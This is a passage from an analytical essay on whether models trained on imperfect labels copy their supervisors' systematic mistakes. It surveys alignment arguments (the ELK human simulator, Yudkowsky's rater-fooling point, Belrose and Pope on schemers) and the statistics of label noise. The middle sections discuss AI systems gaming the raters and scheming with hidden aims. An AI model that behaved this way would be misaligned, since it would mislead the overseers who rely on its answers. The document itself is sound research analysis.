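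Even if they are right, 4,800 is not a forecast for a real network. Bayes' rule uses the total loss over all the labels, so evidence grows with every label. Their formula instead uses the average loss divided by a measure of how freely the weights diffuse, so the balance between loss and prior depends on how the developer trains the network as well as on the number of labels.

The clearest evidence against the Bayesian reading is a proof by Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* They study Guess and Check, which draws random weights until some of them fit the training data, and so amounts to drawing once from a Bayesian posterior. In matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network, they prove that as the network gets wider, Guess and Check ends up predicting new data no better than random weights chosen without looking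 at the training data. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent does well in such cases, so it must add a bias of its own towards some solutions. As the network gets deeper, however, Guess and Check becomes perfect in the limit.

The amount of data seems to matter too. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) compared gradient descent with random sampling in small networks whose weights could take only two values, using images of digits and clothing. With 30 training images of digits, their basic network got 59% of new images right after gradient descent and 29% under random sampling. With 600 images, the figures were 89% and 75%. The gap shrank between 30 and 600 images in every network they tried, though not always steadily. This makes the Bayesian reading more plausible for large data sets, but training on 600 images is very different from training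 a language model.

Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably does not sample from the Bayesian posterior, but they find it reasonable that the prior probability of a whole region of low loss largely determines how often training ends there. This middle position fits the evidence better than either extreme. On their view, enough labels would still outweigh a prior in favour of the truth in neural networks, but the exact number calculated for the Bayesian case would not carry over.

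Training may also never find the better hypothesis. Shaw and colleagues hand-built a network that solved an algorithmic task and had a short description. Their training objective, which adds the length of the network to the length of the data, favoured this network, but standard optimizers starting from random weights failed to find any such solution. Similarly, a supervisor model could give the shortest total description of the labels, and training might still fail to find it.

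## The view that trained students will model the supervisor

Some writers on AI alignment expect a capable enough student to come close to the function with the lowest loss, even if training doesn't find it exactly, and so to learn its supervisor's mistakes along with the subject. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have put the case most directly, both think that training rewards a student for copying predictable mistakes in the labels, though Christiano is more hopeful that developers can do something about it.

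### The case for expecting it

In 2021 Christiano gave two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy, which games the loss, instead of the intended policy of answering honestly. First, if the training data contain predictable errors, the instrumental policy can respond to them strategically and get a lower loss than honesty would. Second, even if the data contain no errors, an AI that already has to predict people for its main job can reuse that machinery to answer questions, whereas honest answers may need new machinery to put the model's knowledge into words.

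Christiano and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the diamond vault. A person produced the labels by watching videos, so a human simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels". Suppose that in one training video a thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy, and the person watching answers that the diamond is still there. The direct translator is penalized for answering that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator repeats the person's mistake and is not penalized. In an appendix on data errors, they conclude that removing this advantage requires, in some sense, zero systematic error.

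Yudkowsky gives his version of this argument in point 20 of "AGI Ruin" (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and that the best predictive explanation of their answers is therefore "one that predicts the systematic errors in our responses". He calls this a fact about the environment rather than the optimizer, so a better learning algorithm would not change it. He adds that such an explanation also predicts that raters will give high scores to cases that fool them, and he expects a system that perfectly learned and maximized those scores to kill the raters.

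The words "compactly describable" matter because, by the coding argument, a supervisor model is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the labels than it takes to describe. "He misreads long proofs" is a short description, so it needs few labels to save more bits than it uses. If a grader's mistakes followed no short rule, a student would need many more labels before modelling them was worthwhile, even if every mistake was predictable in principle.

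### When the labels contain no mistakes

The argument from lower loss applies only when the labels contain mistakes. Without mistakes, the human simulator and the direct translator have the same loss, and which one the student learns depends on its inductive bias. People who hold this view often worry about both cases, but an answer to one worry may not address the other.

Christiano and colleagues describe a world where honesty might not be the simpler thing to learn, even with perfect labels. The world is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The AI models individual cells. People see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they explain what they see with a short list of familiar objects. To answer questions about those objects, a direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each one. A human simulator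 needs only the rules by which people expect the objects to behave. As the objects get larger, these rules grow more slowly than the patterns do, so for large enough objects the human simulator could be the shorter program. A learner that favours short programs would then start with a prior against the direct translator.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, an online post about the vault problem, reaches a different conclusion about a simpler case, where a model learns to answer questions directly from people's correct answers. The post argues that even if reasoning like a human is the easiest way to find those answers, predicting what a human would say is an unnecessary extra step. The model would more likely learn to "just figure out the answer". The post adds that real labels are imperfect, and that the more they reflect human biases, the more likely the model is to learn to predict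 people instead. The conclusions about the two cases are compatible because the simpler one involves no translation from an alien set of concepts. Neither conclusion is supported by a measurement of which function a real network would learn.

Free-text answers can favor a student that predicts the annotator, even when every label is true. A correct answer usually has many possible wordings, and a student trained to reproduce the exact text does better if it can guess which one the annotator would choose. Christiano and colleagues count this arbitrariness as an imperfection in the data because it gives the human simulator a lower loss. This pressure is less worrying than the one from wrong labels, because a student could learn an annotator's phrasing without learning any of the annotator's factual mistakes.

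### How few mistakes are few enough?

Christiano and colleagues set label errors aside for most of their report, for four reasons. They see many plausible ways to reduce the error rate until the training set contains no mistakes. They think reliably learning the direct translator would be hard even then. They also think a method that worked on perfect labels would probably tolerate a few mistakes. Finally, they find the research easier if they start with perfect labels.

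A proposal for getting better labels illustrates the difficulty. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the video using what he knows he did. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, checks them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with anything. A student that simulated the observer would get the label wrong. But a student that checked all 100 weaknesses could get it right while still reasoning entirely in human concepts. The correct labels wouldn't rule out this second student, even though it would miss any tampering that people couldn't have understood.

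Christiano and colleagues suggest several remedies for the mistakes themselves. A developer could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that it is clearly worse than some alternative, so that differences in wording go unpenalized. A second AI could point out how the person might be wrong, so that the person withholds judgment instead of making a confident mistake. Developers could also look for the labels that most influence the student's answers when the two reporters disagree, then recheck or discard those labels.

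The theorem about losses still applies to the more forgiving penalty. This penalty gives many answers the same loss of zero, so the direct translator can tie with the human simulator, but the simulator would still get a lower loss if the supervisor made a confident mistake. The other two remedies change which labels the student sees, and would help only if the AI critic, or the search for influential labels, found the mistakes that people had missed.

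The acceptable error rate depends on the learner. Christiano and colleagues consider a case that requires a rate of one in a billion, and think that realistic levels of care could perhaps achieve it. They note that if 10,000 labels are enough to train the honest reporter, any error rate well below one in 10,000 is low enough.

The Bayesian calculation gives a rough estimate of how many mistakes it takes to outweigh the prior. Suppose the prior favours the truth by 1,000 bits, as before, and the supervisor hypothesis predicts every label with near certainty, including the wrong ones. The best truth hypothesis treats mistakes as rare accidents, so it gives each one a very low probability. Among a billion labels, each mistake shifts the balance towards the supervisor hypothesis by about 26 bits, so about 38 mistakes cancel the prior. Among a million labels, it takes about 65. The number of predictable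 mistakes therefore matters far more than their rate, and collecting more labels with the same error rate favours the supervisor hypothesis further.

A developer might manage this for a narrow question, such as whether a diamond is on its pedestal, where people can decline to answer when unsure. It is much less plausible for general judgments of quality. If raters favour the longer of two answers, a data set of ordinary size will contain far more than 65 predictable mistakes.

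Christiano and colleagues report that Yudkowsky has treated label errors as more central than they do. In an earlier essay, he seemed tentatively optimistic about handling these errors in the machine learning of the time, but expected trouble with sufficiently powerful AI. He wrote that the best possible classifier of the labels "will always pass through User2", the person who supplies the labels in his example. Christiano and colleagues point out that "best possible" could mean the best fit to the training data, the most natural explanation, or the explanation that would do best if the data were extended. If a powerful student learned the last of these, cleaning the training set might not be enough, because the student could still work out what mistakes the person would have made on the examples the developer removed. Christiano and colleagues say their decision to focus on inductive bias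 is consistent with any of these other readings.

### From the lowest loss to a forecast

We can expect training to produce the function with the lowest loss only if the supervisor's errors are systematic, the student can represent them, and training exploits differences in loss that may be small.

There is strong evidence that people err systematically. Their knowledge and reasoning are limited, and their beliefs about the best way to reach a goal also distort the rewards they specify, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. For example, a manager who believes that long conversations make customers happy might give a support assistant a high rating for a long conversation with a customer who only wanted a quick refund. His mistake depends on the length of the conversation, so a student could learn it.

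Whether the student can represent the supervisor's errors varies more. A language model has already been trained on human writing that contains many mistakes, and Christiano and colleagues think a reporter trained jointly with a predictor would almost inevitably reuse the predictor's information about people. They add that a reporter could also learn to model people by itself. An image classifier that starts from random weights has no prior information about human mistakes, but the forager's rule about white balls is simple enough to learn from the photographs.

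The condition about training is the most doubtful. In the grading example, the student that hedged on long proofs but never favoured a false verdict had a loss only 0.018 nats higher than the supervisor model's. The theorem doesn't establish whether gradient descent would ever close a gap that small, and some theorems about limited and early-stopped students give conditions under which it wouldn't.

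Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), criticizes a similar step in arguments about reinforcement learning, the common inference that selecting agents for high reward will produce agents that pursue reward. He replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness and didn't produce animals that pursue it. If an agent receives a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward. He also argues that training can reinforce only what an agent has tried, just as a person who never takes cocaine doesn't become addicted to it, however rewarding it might be.

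Yudkowsky agrees with part of this. Point 16 of the list on MIRI's website is that training hard on a loss doesn't create a system that keeps pursuing that loss in new situations. So point 20 can't depend on the student having low loss as a goal.

A classifier that labels every white ball edible is a supervisor model whether or not it wants anything. Turner limits his argument to a particular family of reinforcement learning methods, though he says a similar lesson applies to loss signals. Parts of the argument do carry over to supervised learning. The example of the red goal matches the case of perfect labels, where the truth and the supervisor's answer are always the same, so training can't select for one over the other. The two first differ when the forager labels a death cap edible. The point about exploration doesn't carry over, because a classifier doesn't have to try a mistake before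 training can push it towards that mistake. If it answers "poisonous" for a death cap, it still receives the forager's label of "edible", and gradient descent pushes it towards that answer.

Turner's objection therefore exposes a gap in this view but doesn't refute it. The low loss of a model of the supervisor is a reason to expect training to move towards one, but doesn't show that training gets there. For chatbots trained with human feedback, the objection applies differently at each stage. The reward model learns from labels by ordinary supervised learning, so training directly pushes it to reproduce the raters' mistakes. The assistant then learns by reinforcement, where the result depends more on what the assistant happens to try.

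People dispute how general Turner's claim is, even for reinforcement learning. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted online, reports that the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce an agent that seeks reward for its own sake, but he now thinks such an agent is more likely than he did in 2022. One of his reasons is that language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it. Similarly, a language model that already understands people's mistakes well when supervised training begins may need only a little training to start predicting them.

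Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object to another argument about what training produces. It holds that AIs will probably become schemers, which behave well in order to pursue hidden aims later, because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. They parody this argument using a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost all the functions that fit those 992 problems give wrong sums elsewhere, so the same reasoning predicts that the network will fail on new problems, but such networks generalize. They also describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately found networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples. Ordinary training avoided these networks, even though they were close to the good ones it finds.

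This is a good objection to anyone who expects a human simulator merely because there are many ways to fail to be honest. It has much less force when the labels contain systematic errors, because the argument then compares losses rather than counting possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes a counting argument as one that applies when there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome, and a lower loss is such a reason. The addition problems also had correct answers, so success on them shows that networks find patterns beyond their training examples but leaves open which pattern they find when the labels are systematically wrong.

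Even Belrose and Pope's account of training somewhat supports the view that students copy the supervisor. They write that gradient descent shapes virtually all AIs "to mimic some training data distribution". If the training data contain a supervisor's regular mistakes, a student that mimics the data well will make those mistakes too. They also say that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change. That tendency might keep a student from learning complicated mistakes, but it could make simple ones worse. For example, "white balls are edible" is a smoother rule than one that depends on a faint outline inside the ball.

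Later, in the comments on the essay, a reviewer called its central point important but added that the simplest generalization need not be the one people want, citing Yudkowsky's point 20. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, replied that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, because a shorter description leaves more bits free to take any value. The reviewer then sharply lowered his rating of the essay. If Byrnes is right, an argument about how many networks behave in a given way has to weight them by simplicity, and with that weighting the parody no longer predicts that networks will fail to generalize.

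The same reviewer described a 2023 experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes, so that going right no longer always led to it, the AI learned to collect it. Similarly, a few death caps among several thousand photographs could be enough to teach a classifier the forager's mistake. But collecting a coin is simple to learn, and a student might need far more examples to pick up a complicated pattern of mistakes.

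## The view that supervisor errors average out

Statisticians who study label noise (wrong labels in training data) have shown that even a perfect model of the supervisor can give correct answers, sometimes far more often than the supervisor does. They don't dispute the theorem about losses, but they argue that a good forecast of the supervisor's labels contains information about the truth, and that a developer can often recover it by choosing carefully how to turn the forecast into an answer.

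### From truth to label

Consider a reviewer who inspects machine parts for flaws. He misses a share e0 of the flawed parts and wrongly flags a share e1 of the sound ones, and within each group his mistakes fall at random. Let p be the probability that a part is flawed, given what the student can see of it. The reviewer may flag the part because it is flawed and he notices, which has probability (1 − e0)p. Or he may flag it although it is sound, which has probability e1(1 − p). Adding the two gives

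P(flag) = (1 − e0 − e1)p + e1

*Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (Novello and Tonello, 2025) proves that a family of losses that includes log loss leads a classifier to exactly this forecast.

On a graph, the formula is a straight line from e1 for a part that is certainly sound to 1 − e0 for one that is certainly flawed. If the two error rates add up to less than 1, the line slopes upward, so parts that are more likely to be flawed are more likely to be flagged. A perfect model of this reviewer then ranks the parts in the right order, even if he is careless. If the rates add up to exactly 1, the line is flat and his flags carry no information. If they add up to more than 1, the line slopes downward and the model ranks the parts in reverse order.

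When the two error rates are equal and below one half, a part with a 50% chance of being flawed also has a 50% chance of being flagged, and any part that is more likely flawed than sound is more likely to be flagged than not. A reviewer who errs 40% of the time in both directions still flags a part that is certainly flawed 60% of the time, so a student that always gives the reviewer's most likely label gets every clear case right.

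With more than two categories, a supervisor can be wrong most of the time and still choose the right label more often than any other. If he sorts pictures into ten categories, gets 20% right and spreads his errors evenly, each wrong category receives about 9% of the labels. In general, with K categories and evenly spread errors, the right label is the most common as long as the error rate is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten categories. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that below this limit certain deep networks approach the best possible accuracy as the number of labels grows, with no special treatment of the errors. But if the errors are concentrated, as when a supervisor who misreads a handwritten 3 always writes 4, the limit drops to 50%.

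### Class-preserving noise

Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, call noise class-preserving if, for every input, the most likely label is the same as the most likely true category. They prove that under this condition a classifier minimizes the error rate on the noisy labels if and only if it minimizes the error rate on the correct ones. This is because the classifier with the lowest error rate picks the most probable category for each input, and class-preserving noise doesn't change which category that is. If the noise did change it for some inputs that occur, the classifier that best matched the labels would get those inputs wrong. For example, if annotators label most wolves as dogs, the classifier that best matches their labels calls wolves dogs.

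The theorem compares a classifier with every possible alternative, whereas a developer usually has only a few to choose from. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 parts are flawed, and that a reviewer flags 60 of these and none of the sound ones. The noise in his labels is class-preserving if the student can tell flawed parts from sound ones, because he flags flawed parts more often than not. Now suppose the developer has two classifiers. The first catches all 100 flaws but also flags 50 sound parts, so it makes 50 mistakes. The second flags nothing and makes 100 mistakes. The first disagrees with 90 of the reviewer's labels and the second with only 60, so a developer who relied on the labels would pick the worse classifier. Consistent with the theorem, a perfect classifier would disagree with only 40 labels, fewer than either of these, but the developer doesn't have one.

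Toner and Storkey prove that only one kind of noise makes it safe, for every set of classifiers and every data set, to choose the classifier that agrees best with the labels. The noise must have the same error rate for all inputs, spread its errors evenly over the wrong categories, and be class-preserving. In one example, they used decision trees, which classify items through a series of simple tests, on data with a 42% error rate where a mislabelled item always went to one particular wrong category. The tree that agreed best with these labels had a true accuracy 18% below that of the best tree. A neural network they trained on the same data didn't have this problem, although their theory doesn't explain why.

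### Correcting for known error rates

Some noise that isn't class-preserving can still be undone. Suppose the reviewer misses 60% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound parts. If a part is flawed with probability p, the reviewer flags it with probability 0.35p + 0.05. The best forecast of a flag is then at most 0.40, even for a part that is certainly flawed. A developer who follows the usual practice of rejecting parts when the student's forecast exceeds 0.5 will never reject anything.

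The developer can fix this by moving the threshold. When p is 0.5, a part is as likely to be flawed as sound, and the forecast is 0.225. If he rejects every part with a forecast above 0.225, he makes the same decisions as he would with a student trained on correct labels. But he has to know the error rates to find that number. If he believed that the reviewer missed only 20% of flaws, he would set the threshold at 0.425 and still reject nothing.

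He doesn't always need the exact rates, though. If every part were visibly flawed or visibly sound, all the forecasts would be either 0.40 or 0.05, and any threshold between them would work. If he only wants to reinspect the hundred most suspicious parts, he can take them from the top of the student's ranking without knowing either rate.

Ignoring unequal supervisor error rates also does less harm when both are below one half. Priebe and colleagues cite a 1992 result by Gábor Lugosi on how much it can raise the student's error rate when the student learns from very many labels. With supervisor error rates of 30% and 10%, the student's error rate can double, so a student that would have been wrong on 3% of parts after training on correct labels could be wrong on 6%. If the input fully determines the correct label, the lowest possible error rate is zero, and it remains zero when doubled.

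A developer can also build the correction into training. Natarajan and colleagues published two methods for yes-or-no labels in 2013. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) gives two procedures for neural networks with any number of categories. Both start from a matrix T that lists how often the supervisor assigns each label to examples of each true category.

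The "backward" procedure multiplies the losses by the inverse of T. For the reviewer with error rates of 60% and 5%, the corrected loss for a flag is 2.71 times the ordinary loss for "flawed" minus 1.71 times the ordinary loss for "sound". The corrected loss for a pass is 1.14 times the ordinary loss for "sound" minus 0.14 times the ordinary loss for "flawed". These weights cancel the reviewer's errors on average. The reviewer flags a flawed part 40% of the time and passes it 60% of the time. Averaging the two corrected losses in those proportions cancels the terms for "sound" and leaves exactly the ordinary loss for "flawed". In the same way, the average for a sound part is the ordinary loss for "sound". With enough labels, the student therefore learns what it would have learned from correct ones.

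Under log loss, the negative terms let a student push the corrected loss towards minus infinity by becoming ever more certain about a flagged part, which rewards memorizing individual flags. This may be one reason Toner and Storkey count backward corrections among the losses that tend to overfit. The weights also grow without limit as the sum of the two error rates approaches 1, so a very unreliable reviewer requires many more labels.

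The "forward" procedure keeps the loss unchanged and converts the student's output before scoring it. The student gives its probability p that the part is flawed, the training program converts this into 0.35p + 0.05, and log loss compares the result with the reviewer's label. If a part is certain to be flawed, expected loss is lowest when the converted forecast is 0.40, which requires p to be 1. The whole system still models the supervisor, as the scoring-rule theorem requires, but the developer has supplied the formula that describes the reviewer's mistakes, so the student only has to predict whether the part is flawed.

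Novello and Tonello propose a correction that requires no change to training. The developer takes an ordinary student's probability for each answer and subtracts the rate at which the supervisor wrongly gives that answer. When a flaw is certain, the student forecasts a flag with probability 0.40 and a pass with probability 0.60. Subtracting 0.05 from the flag and 0.60 from the pass leaves 0.35 and zero, so the corrected answer is "flawed". This is equivalent to moving the threshold for a flag to 0.225. They also show that log loss needs no correction when errors are spread evenly over the wrong categories, contrary to what many earlier papers had claimed.

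### Giving the most common answer

As the grading example showed, a student can outperform its supervisor even without a correction if it always gives the most likely label. If the supervisor model had drawn each mark at random from its forecast, it would have reproduced the grader's errors and matched his 78%.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) extended this idea to a student with many teachers. In its model, a randomly chosen expert answers each question, and a student trained on log loss learns the average of the experts' answer distributions. Drawing an answer from this average is like letting a randomly chosen expert answer, so the student's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

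The most common answer among several supervisors can be much better than any one supervisor's answers. Suppose three chess players each know one phase of the game perfectly and move at random in the other two, and every position has ten legal moves, only one of them good. Each player finds the good move 40% of the time. In any position, one player always chooses the good move and the other two each choose it 10% of the time, so the good move gets 40% of the combined probability and each bad move gets less than 7%. A student that draws moves from this distribution also finds the good move 40% of the time, but one that always plays the most common move finds it every time.

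To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained language models on records of chess games from the website Lichess. Each model learned to predict the next character in a record and was never given the rules or a view of the board. They left out players rated above 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. They then varied the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely output, and measured each model's strength in 300 games against a chess program. At a temperature close to zero, where a model nearly always plays its most likely move, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model capped at 1000 improved mostly because the lower temperature avoided blunders in a small number of positions.

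The third model, capped at 1500, did not outperform the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who does the same. If so, stronger players would differ less from one another and would share the mistakes they still made. The data fit this explanation, since players in the games capped at 1500 varied less in their choice of moves. But the researchers could measure this only in positions that occur often, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

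Zhang and colleagues caution that the result shows a model removing errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts. The chess players' mistakes averaged out because different players made different ones. If a thousand foragers had all learned from the same faulty guidebook, they would all label the death caps edible, and the most common answer would be wrong.

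### When wrong labels outnumber correct ones

Averaging stops working on the long proofs in the grading example. The grader gives the wrong verdict on 70% of them, so his error rates on valid and invalid long proofs are both 0.7. These rates add up to 1.4, which is above 1, so a valid long proof is less likely to be marked "valid" than an invalid one.

Collecting more labels makes this worse. One such grader has a 70% chance of giving a wrong verdict on a long proof. If 11 graders with the same weakness mark it independently and the majority decides, the chance rises to 92%, and with 101 graders it is above 99.9%. The same happens when a student pools the marks on many similar long proofs. It might still get some long proofs right by luck when it has few labels, but as it gets more, it learns reliably that the grader usually marks valid ones invalid, and it gives the grader's most likely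 mark as its answer.

Loss correction can also backfire if the developer knows only the grader's average error rate, which is 22% for both valid and invalid proofs. The forward procedure then converts the student's probability p into 0.56p + 0.22. To match the grader's 30% rate of "valid" marks on valid long proofs, p has to be 0.14. The correction therefore lowers the student's probability that a valid long proof is valid from 30% to 14%, because it assumes that the grader is right 78% of the time on every kind of proof.

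| Valid proof | Student's chance that it is valid, uncorrected | Corrected with the average error rate | Corrected with the error rate for that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Long | 30% | 14% | 100% |

The last column shows that the correction itself is sound, but to use it the developer would have to know that length matters and how often the grader errs at each length.

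### What survives when errors depend on the input

Errors can depend on the input without doing this much damage. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) let both error rates vary from one input to the next. The formula from truth to label still holds at each input, using that input's rates. They prove that if the two rates are equal at each input and always below one half, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the correct ones. A grader who was right on 90% of short proofs and 55% of long ones would therefore not change which classifier is best, even though a student could predict where he tends to go wrong.

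They also give a bound for students that don't fit the labels as well as possible. If the supervisor's highest error rate on any input is 45%, a student whose agreement with the labels is within 1 percentage point of the best possible is guaranteed to have accuracy within 10 points of the best possible. If the highest error rate is 40%, the student's accuracy is guaranteed to be within 5 points. The student therefore has to fit the labels more closely to get a useful guarantee when the supervisor is close to guessing on some inputs.

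The result holds only for a threshold of 50%, which is a serious limit when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a developer wants to reject any part with more than a 10% chance of being flawed. If the reviewer always labels that kind of part correctly, the developer should reject it when the predicted chance of a flag exceeds 10%. If the reviewer errs 40% of the time, the threshold should be 42%. The developer therefore needs to know the reviewer's error rate for each kind of part to set the right threshold.

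Even the ranking of parts by their chance of being flawed can come out wrong. A part with a 90% chance of being flawed, of a kind that the reviewer mislabels 40% of the time, has a 58% chance of being flagged. A part with a 70% chance of being flawed, of a kind he never mislabels, has a 70% chance of being flagged and so ranks higher. Menon and colleagues show that the order is preserved if mistakes become rarer as the truth becomes clearer (with a further condition if the two error rates differ). This is plausible for a tired annotator sorting blurry digits, but much less plausible for the forager, who is confidently wrong about a death cap that can be identified from its cut surface.

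Another approach is to trust only the clearest forecasts. *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the developer knows an upper limit on each error rate but not the rates themselves. Suppose the reviewer misses at most 60% of any kind of flaw and wrongly flags at most 5% of any kind of sound part. A part that is more likely flawed than sound must then get a flag at least 20% of the time, so any part with a forecast below 0.20 is probably sound. By a similar argument, any part with a forecast above 0.525 is probably flawed. The developer can relabel both groups with confidence.

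Forecasts between these limits don't determine the correct label, and here they include the certain flaw at 0.40. Leaving out the middle group would give the student no examples of the hardest parts, so Cheng and colleagues have someone check a random sample of it, and they give the checked examples extra weight. In one test on image data, they let error rates go as high as 50% in both directions. A classifier trained on the noisy labels was right 69% of the time, and one trained only on the automatically relabelled examples was right 64% of the time. Adding 20 checked labels to the relabelled examples raised accuracy from 64% to 76%, compared with 83% for a classifier trained on correct labels. Adding the same 20 to the noisy data barely helped.

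Cheng and colleagues also assume that the two error rates add up to less than 1 at every input. This assumption fails for the long proofs, so the developer needs either the grader's error rate on them or verdicts from someone more reliable. If he had 20 long proofs checked, he would find the grader right on only about six. If he instead drew 20 proofs from the whole set, only about four would be long, and the grader's overall score of about 16 out of 20 would give him little reason to look further.

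## The view that limited or early-stopped students filter out errors

In practice, students usually don't reach the function with the lowest loss, and some theorists think this is why they can outperform their supervisors. In their view, a student that can't express the supervisor's errors, or that stops training before it has learned them, may end up closer to the truth than its labels are. Unlike averaging, this could in principle remove errors that the supervisor makes every time.

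### Students that cannot express the error

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student that predicts a number and whose last layer is the only one trained. The earlier layers stay fixed and turn each input into a list of numbers, called a representation. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The functions the student can compute this way form a flat space: adding two of them, or multiplying one by a constant, gives another. With squared loss and unlimited labels, training picks the function in this space closest to the supervisor's labels, which is called the projection of the labels onto the space.

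Let f be the truth, w the supervisor's labels and s the student trained on them, and suppose that f lies in the student's space. The misfit is the average of (w − s)². Since w − f is the sum of w − s and s − f, squaring and averaging gives

average (w − f)² = average (w − s)² + average (s − f)² + 2 × average (w − s)(s − f)

The last term is zero because s − f is in the space, as both s and f are, and w − s has zero average product with every function in the space. If it had a nonzero average product with one of them, adding or subtracting a little of that function would bring the student closer to the labels, and s would not be the closest function. The supervisor's error is therefore the misfit plus the student's error, so the student's gain over the supervisor equals the misfit. This is Pythagoras's theorem, with the supervisor's error as the square of the longest side of a right triangle.

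Suppose the supervisor's error has a part of size 1 inside the student's space and a part of size 2 at right angles to that space. The supervisor's squared error is 1 + 4 = 5. The student copies only the part inside its space, so its squared error is 1. The student's squared error is therefore 4 lower than the supervisor's, which equals the misfit, the squared distance between the two.

The example of the appraiser who adds 20,000 for every swimming pool can produce exactly these numbers. Suppose that one house in five has a pool, that pools add nothing to the right price, and that the appraiser makes no other errors. The student sees photographs that show the pools, but its fixed layers pass on only features unrelated to them, such as floor area. The appraiser's error is systematic, because it can be predicted from the photographs, but the student can't reproduce it. The student gets closest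 to his valuations by adding 4,000 to the right price of every house. Measured in units of 4,000, the appraiser is off by 5 on a fifth of the houses, for an average squared error of 5. The student is off by 1 on every house, for an average squared error of 1.

The student has mostly spread the error out rather than removed it. It overvalues the four houses in five that the appraiser got exactly right. The appraiser and the student both have a mean absolute error of 4,000. The student scores better only because squared loss counts one error of 20,000 as 25 times as bad as one of 4,000.

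If the developer adds pools to the representation, the student's space will contain the appraiser's valuations. Training then reproduces them exactly, and the misfit and the gain both fall to zero. This argument requires a space large enough to contain the truth and small enough to leave out the supervisor's errors. Making the student more capable helps with the first requirement but makes the second harder to meet.

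Charikar and colleagues' theorem also covers convex sets of functions, which contain the straight line between any two of their members but may have edges. For these sets, the gain is at least the misfit. If the last term in the formula above were negative, a small step from s towards f would stay inside the set and bring the student closer to the labels. This is impossible because s is already the function in the set closest to the labels. So the term is zero or positive, and any positive value adds to the gain.

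### When the truth is outside the space

The identity changes if the student can't express the truth either. Call the part of the truth outside the student's space a, and the part of the supervisor's labels outside it b. The student drops b entirely, so the misfit is the average of b². Working through the same algebra, the gain is

misfit − 2 × average of ab

If the supervisor knows something true that the student can't express, a and b overlap, and the gain is smaller than the misfit and can even be negative. Suppose pools really do add 20,000 to the price of a house. The labels, the student and its misfit of 4 are the same as before, but the appraiser's error is now zero and the student's is 4, so the misfit measures how much accuracy the student has lost.

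A developer who has only the appraiser's labels can't tell these two cases apart. The misfit measures how far the student has moved from its supervisor, but the developer needs some outside knowledge of the truth to tell whether the student moved in the right direction.

Charikar and colleagues prove a general version in which the truth is a squared distance ε from the nearest function in the student's set. The gain is then at least the misfit minus three terms. The first shrinks with the square root of ε, and the other two shrink as the number of labels grows. The square root weakens the guarantee, because reducing ε by a factor of 100 reduces the first term by only a factor of 10.

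In their experiments on artificial data, a two-layer network supervised an eight-layer one, and the student's gain in accuracy almost exactly equaled the misfit over 100 tasks. When they swapped the two networks, the misfit instead matched the student's loss of accuracy, as in the second version of the pool example. The bigger network was not always the better student. When they gave both networks much less data to learn their representations from, the two-layer network learned the better one, and training the eight-layer network on its labels reduced accuracy.

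They also tried predicting properties of molecules, using a standard-sized molecular language model as the student and eight much smaller ones as supervisors. The theorem suggests choosing the student for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit is smallest. On a data set called Lipop, the student chosen this way had the lowest true error, but that error was 1.07, not the 0.90 the identity predicts, so the student's gain over its supervisor was smaller than its misfit. The rule also requires the developer to know each supervisor's true error, which takes at least some correct labels.

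### Extending the result to log loss

Classifiers and language models mostly train on log loss, which the original theorem doesn't cover. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to Bregman divergences, which include squared distance and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A version of Pythagoras's theorem holds for all of them. If the student's set of functions is convex and contains the truth, the student's expected log loss on the truth is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

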